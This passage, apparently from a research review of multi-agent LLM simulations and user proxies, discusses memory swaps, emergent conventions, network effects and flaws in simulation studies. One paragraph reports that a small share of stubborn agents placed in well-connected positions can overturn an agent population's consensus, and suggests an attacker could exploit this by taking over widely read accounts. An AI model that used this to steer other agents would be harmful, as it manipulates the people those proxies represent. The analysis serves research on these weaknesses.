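| Gemini 3.8 Flash as the model | 1 | 39 |

With Gemini, the average agent stayed in contact with most of the population, so agents do not always narrow their contacts to a few partners. The personas and the means of contact also mattered. Agents that had only the public feed formed more lasting pairs and larger cliques.

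The repeated pairs also did not appear with another model, Llama. In its ten runs, no pair lasted in four or more, although 1.9 such pairs would be expected from the shuffled networks. The other personas showed no excess either, but five runs are too few to detect an effect of the original size. Alisch and colleagues therefore have good evidence that particular pairs recur in one set-up, but no evidence yet that they recur in others.

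Their experiments with memory may be more useful for understanding proxies. They added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to one world, then swapped either its persona or its memory with those of 20 ordinary agents. Either swap moved the recipient's scores on a set of personality tests about 60% of the way towards the other agent's. By the end of that world, the authoritarian agent had stopped doing anything. When an ordinary agent received its memory and conversation history, it too did nothing on the platforms for 24 hours, while an unaltered copy performed 49 actions.

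All the exchanges involved the same authoritarian agent, so the 60% figure may not hold for other agents. Still, a user who writes a careful profile but never reads the memory file may be overlooking much of what determines the proxy's behaviour.

### Preferences that only appear in groups

Sometimes a group of agents develops a preference that none of them has alone. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) showed this with a game. In each round, two agents from a group of 24 each name a letter. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five rounds and doesn't know that it belongs to a group.

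When agents could choose among ten letters, the whole group usually settled on one within about 15 rounds, although nothing rewarded group-wide agreement. Groups settled on some letters much more often than others. In a version with only Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 had no significant preference in their first two rounds, but by the third they chose M 56.3% of the time.

The preference came from how the agents reacted to failure. Agents that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, while agents that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. The small advantage for M then grew because agents that encountered M more often also succeeded with it more often.

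The letters are meaningless, and users' real views would presumably influence a proxy more than a slight preference for M. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on testing proxies one at a time. A hundred proxies could each seem neutral about the wording of an agreement when tested alone and still converge on the same wording whenever they negotiate.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also added stubborn agents that always named the losing letter. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up from 2% to 67% of the group to overturn an established choice. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, found that the share needed also depends on the agents' positions in the network. They simulated 10,000 agents, using tables of how four models respond instead of running the models each time. On the network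 with the most uneven connections, stubborn agents typically had to make up 16% of the population if placed at random, but only 3% if they held the best-connected positions. An attacker on a forum might therefore get further by taking over a few widely read accounts than by registering thousands of new ones.

The network of contacts changed which option won in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement. In one, GPT-4o agents chose between "she" and "he". "She" won every run in which any agent could meet any other, while "he" won 95% of runs in which each agent had only four contacts. A platform that controls which proxies can contact each other may therefore sometimes determine what they agree on.

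Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models' training data may have included text about such games. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. The group's agreement could therefore come from published research in the training data. In a *Reply* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that, from each model's perspective, it was playing against one partner. If every agent kept repeating its first successful choice, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. Familiarity with the game also wouldn't explain why groups choose M over Q, or why a small minority can overturn a settled choice.

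The reply seems right about M and Q. The objection matters most to researchers who want to learn about people, and Flint Ashery and colleagues say they are not using agents as stand-ins for people. If proxies on a real platform would also recognise a coordination game and play it as textbooks describe, a simulation in which agents do so is accurate.

### A live network without users

*AI-Gram* (Shin, 2026) describes a site that is somewhere between a simulation and a live platform. It had 1,007 agents, which posted pictures and replied to one another, often with new pictures. The site runs continuously and in public, so nobody resets it between experiments. But the agents don't represent real people; each has an assigned persona, such as a watercolour painter or a photographer of birds of prey. People can only view and like posts.

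The agents produced 498 chains of picture replies, the longest with 60 pictures. No prompt asked for the chains, so in that sense they were spontaneous, as Shin calls them. But replying with a picture was one of only six actions an agent could choose, so the chains are not very surprising.

Agents across the site also kept their own styles and did not drift towards those of the agents they dealt with. In one chain about a lion, each agent drew the lion in its own way. Shin suggests that this is partly because the persona comes first in every prompt and the agents keep no lasting memory of one another. That fits the memory exchanges in the fifty-agent world, where accumulated experience changed agents a great deal. An OpenClaw proxy has a lasting memory, so its character may be less stable than those of the agents on AI-Gram.

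### Agents that can guess the purpose of the study

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) makes the broadest case against simulations. Its September 2026 version covers 576 simulations from 350 papers. When given each simulation's instructions, six current models correctly identified what the study was testing 65.2% of the time, and classified 50.6% of the instructions as steering agents towards a result.

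In total, the reviewers looked for six flaws.

| Flaw | How it can create a false result | Simulations with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Agents have no distinct profiles | one model's defaults look like a group reaching agreement | 14.6% |
| Agents don't really interact | an agent responds to figures the researchers wrote, not to other agents | 7.4% |
| Agents have no lasting memory | beliefs and relationships cannot develop | 16.5% |
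| The prompt steers the agents | obedience looks like spontaneous behaviour | 53.3% |
| Agents can guess the purpose | they act out a result they have read about | 62.3% |
| No comparison with data about people | agreement with a theory passes for agreement with real life | 63.9% |

The shares for steering and guessing differ slightly from the headline figures because a simulation counted as flawed when at least three of the six models detected the problem. Overall, 91.1% of simulations had at least one flaw.

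The figure for steering is rough. GPT-5.6 objected to 72% of the instructions and Gemini 3.7 to only 27%, and the models' agreement with human reviewers was moderate on average. Models also tended to object when researchers gave agents personalities, which the human reviewers considered necessary. The figure for guessing is more reliable, since a model either names the experiment or doesn't. It probably also rises with better models. Older models guessed right 50.8% of the time in a pilot review, though that review covered fewer papers.

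Simulations of what proxies do had a mixed record. Models could usually identify classic bargaining games but had more trouble with group deliberation, where about 71% of simulations passed. Only about 15% of negotiation simulations were properly compared with data about people. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), an earlier review, also found that researchers rarely checked their simulations well enough, and argued that language models may make checking harder because their behavior is hard to explain.

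### What happened on the reruns

The reviewers then repeated five published simulations with the flaws removed.

- **Fake news.** The original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. Without that line, the share of agents that believed the fake news fell from 56% to 33%.
- **Friends and enemies.** A well-known theory predicts that groups of three will settle into stable patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. When the prompt listed every relationship, 60.7% of the groups did, and some agents cited the theory in their reasoning. When agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, 34.4% did.
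- **Passing on a message.** The original agents had instructions to repeat a message "as accurately as possible", and they did so fairly well. Without the instruction, the message changed faster, about as much as when agents had orders to be inaccurate.
- **Following the crowd.** Agents changed their answers more readily when the prompt stated how many others disagreed than when they heard the others' views in a discussion.
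- **Making friends.** The original agents saw how many friends everyone had, and a few became very popular. The same thing happened when agents had to get to know one another by talking.

The fake news rerun is the most convincing, because the reviewers removed one instruction and the effect shrank. The friends and crowd reruns are harder to interpret. An agent that has to work out from conversation who likes whom may get it wrong, which would also reduce the number of stable patterns. The reviewers picked five studies that already had a serious flaw, so the reruns can't show how many of the other 571 would fail.

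### What a simulation leaves out about proxies

*The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies that examine only how machines behave. Simulations of proxies partly fit this description, because the agents are the same software that people would use. But the users are invented, as in the simulated policy discussions by Anthis and colleagues.

An invented user usually consists of a written profile, and the proxy often receives that same profile. When it does, the proxy knows everything important about the user. But Ruth's trouble arose because she had never told anyone why she kept Tuesdays free. Researchers could hide part of a profile from the proxy, but they would have to guess what real people leave out.

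Researchers must also decide how often simulated users correct their proxies. Few Habermolt users ever fixed a misstated opinion. A simulation built on the reasonable assumption that most people would do so would have made the site look much more accurate than it was.

Real users can also leave. Most of Moltbook's early agents have stopped taking part, whereas the fifty agents in the simulation stayed until the researchers stopped the run. The people who remain on a platform are probably those whose proxies serve them well or those who have stopped checking, and a simulation with a fixed population cannot show which.

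Finally, no real person bears the consequences of what agents do in a simulation. After one exchange of memories in the fifty-agent world, an agent sent 1,148 messages in a day, while its unaltered copy sent 53. A real user whose proxy did this might have lost friends, or at least switched it off.

### Testing a simulation against a live group

Researchers could measure how much these gaps matter by predicting a live group's behaviour before it happens. *Deliberate Lab* (2025) describes free software that would make such a study easier to run by letting any number of people and models interact in real time. The study could split 400 people into 20 groups of 20, since a single live group would provide evidence as weak as that from a single simulated town.

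1. Each person sets up a proxy through an interview. The group has real things to arrange, such as meetings between members and the division of a few hundred dollars.
2. Before the proxies meet, the researchers copy all their files and simulate each group ten times, with a model playing the users. They publish their predictions.
3. The live groups run for a month. In ten groups chosen at random, users can correct their proxies whenever they like. In the other ten, they can only watch. Anyone can leave, and the researchers record when and why.
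4. The researchers compare the predictions with what happened.

If the simulation did well for the groups that only watched and badly for the others, the missing corrections would be the likely cause of the poor results. If it did badly for both, the cause would be something else, perhaps people leaving or how the agents behaved.

The predictions should also have to beat a simple method, such as pairing up the most sociable people. Suppose 12 of the 190 possible pairs in a group of 20 become lasting contacts, and the simulation's 12 best guesses include three of them. Random guessing would find about 0.8 on average. If pairing up the most sociable people would find two, the simulation has added one correct pair per group over that method.

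The researchers would need to check individuals as well as groups. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared agents with people in an earlier cooperation experiment, and found that agents can match a group's overall result without behaving as the individuals did. A simulation could likewise predict exactly how a group would divide its money but get most members' wishes wrong. Each person should therefore say privately what they wanted before seeing what their proxy, or its simulated copy, did for them.
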